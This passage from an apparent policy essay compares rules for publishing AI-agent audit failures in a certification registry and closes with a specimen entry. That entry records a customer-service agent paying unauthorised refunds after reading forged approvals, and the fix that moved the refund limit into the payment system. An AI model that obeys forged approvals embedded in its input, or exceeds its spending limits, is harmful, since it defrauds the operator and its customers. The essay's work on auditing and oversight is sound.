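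After an agent passes a retest, the registry should list the earlier failure in the agent's history. The failure is still evidence of how carefully the operator tests an agent before vouching for it, but that evidence weakens each year, so the entry should eventually expire. The registry should also attach the history to the operator, or Fellgate could relaunch the same agent under a new name with a clean record.

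### Publication may bring lawsuits or breach confidentiality

An operator might sue the registry over an entry it considered wrong. Customers might sue the operator and use the entry as evidence that the operator knew about a fault. Duball describes litigation as a growing business risk in AI. Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over a hacking incident. Those examples concern harm from AI systems, not published audit results.

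The registry's best protection is a contract, signed by the operator before the audit, that lists exactly what the registry will publish. The entry would contain only facts, such as the test, the number of failures and the date. The operator could correct factual errors before publication and add a reply afterwards.

Customers' lawsuits are harder to prevent, and perhaps should not be prevented. An operator that knows about a serious fault and keeps selling the agent may be liable even if the registry publishes nothing, since a court may order the operator to hand over the private report. But this risk could persuade some operators that it is safer not to look for faults.

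Changing the contracts would meet most of the confidentiality objection. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators now negotiate individual contracts with strict secrecy, and sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was. A standard contract could make a short list of fields public and keep everything else private. Operators would also want a chance to contest redactions, as the drug company that petitioned the FDA did. A fixed publication date would keep such disputes from blocking publication.

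### Six publication rules compared

| Rule | Objections it meets | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | All except lenient auditors, whom outsiders can't spot | Every failure |
| Publish pass rates only | Noisy tests, attackers, harm to small developers, stale results, most lawsuits | Which agents failed |
| Share refusals among certifiers | Attackers, public harm to small developers, most confidentiality problems | Every failure, as far as buyers can tell |
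| Name agents after a cure period | Attackers and stale results, if the repair comes in time; some of the noise and the harm to small developers | Failures that the operator repairs in time, and all others until the deadline |
| Show first failures once the agent passes | Attackers, stale results, some of the harm to small developers | Agents that never pass |
| Name agents at once | None, without further safeguards | Private rehearsals, and faults in agents that nobody audits |

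Publishing each auditor's pass rate would help buyers spot lenient auditors, but operators could use the same figures to choose an auditor that passes, say, 98% of agents. A high rate may also just mean that the auditor's clients were well prepared. If the registry assigned auditors at random, both problems would mostly disappear, because operators couldn't pick lenient auditors and every auditor would get a similar mix of agents.

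Sharing refusals among certifiers, as Article 45 of the EU's AI Act requires, makes it harder to try one certifier after another until one grants a certificate. But a lenient certifier can ignore the warning, and a mistaken refusal can keep counting against a sound agent without buyers seeing or questioning it. Sharing refusals only among certifiers would also have left Fellgate's self-certification up through the spring.

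A cure period gives operators a strong reason to make repairs. American audit firms get twelve months, which is far too long for a product that changes every few weeks. In the 1,000-agent example, suppose operators repair half of the unsound agents that failed, and every failed agent gets one retest before the deadline. The registry would then name 150 agents instead of 380, and only 22 of them would be sound, down from 60. Buyers would never learn that the other 230 agents had failed once, and 32 of those would still be unsound.

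Showing failures only after an agent passes would favor agents that never pass. In the same example, the 230 agents that passed the retest would have a failure on their record, while the 150 that failed twice would have none. An operator with a bad result could protect its reputation by giving up on certification and going back to vouching for itself. The FDA's first batch of published rejection letters likewise left out products that had not since been approved.

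Only immediate naming would have warned a shop that was about to buy Fellgate's agent in May. But it is also the rule most likely to scare operators away from certification, and the one under which they gain the most from a lenient auditor.

A combination would work better than any of the six:

1. The registry marks the agent "under audit" on the day testing starts and suspends its self-certification.
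2. The operator has 90 days to repair faults, ask for a second opinion and take a retest.
3. If a fault could do serious harm in the meantime, the operator must switch off the affected tool and warn its customers. If it refuses, the registry publishes the failure immediately.
4. On day 90 the registry publishes the first result, whether it was a pass or a failure, along with any repair and retest.

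The registry has to hold back passes for the 90 days as well. If it published them straight away, buyers would soon realise that any agent still "under audit" after a few weeks had failed, and the delay would no longer protect operators whose agents fail. Operators with good agents would therefore wait up to three months for a certificate, which gives them another reason to avoid audits. A shorter period would reduce the wait, but Fellgate needed about two months to get from its first audit to its retest.

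### A specimen entry

Under this combined rule, and with an auditor chosen by lot, Fellgate's entry might look like this. The dates and the number of retests are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and operator | Customer-service agent, version 3, from Fellgate |
| Status | Certified since 13 July 2026 |
| Scope | The named model version; access to the order database, payment system and email; refunds of up to £100 without approval |
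| Depth of audit | Test conversations with a copy of the agent, and a check of its payment settings |
| Auditor | The registry drew the auditor by lot and paid it from the common fund |
| Self-certification | Fellgate declared in January 2026 that the agent never exceeded its refund limit. The first audit contradicted this. |
| Attempts | Two. Fellgate declares no other outside tests of this agent. |
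| First audit | 14 April 2026: failed. In 12 of 200 test conversations, the agent paid an unauthorised refund after reading a forged approval. |
| Severity | Critical. The payment log confirms the refunds. |
| Interim measure | Fellgate switched off automatic refunds and warned its customers on 15 April 2026 |
| Repair | Fellgate moved the refund limit from the model's instructions to the payment system, which rejects larger refunds without a staff code |
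| Retest | 18 June 2026: passed. The agent made no unauthorised refunds in 300 attempts, which included new kinds of forged approval. |
| Operator's reply | "We had tested the limit with ordinary requests but not with forged approvals. It no longer depends on the model." |
| Expiry of the certificate | 12 July 2027, or earlier if Fellgate changes the model, the tools or the refund limit |
| Expiry of the failure record | 12 July 2029 |
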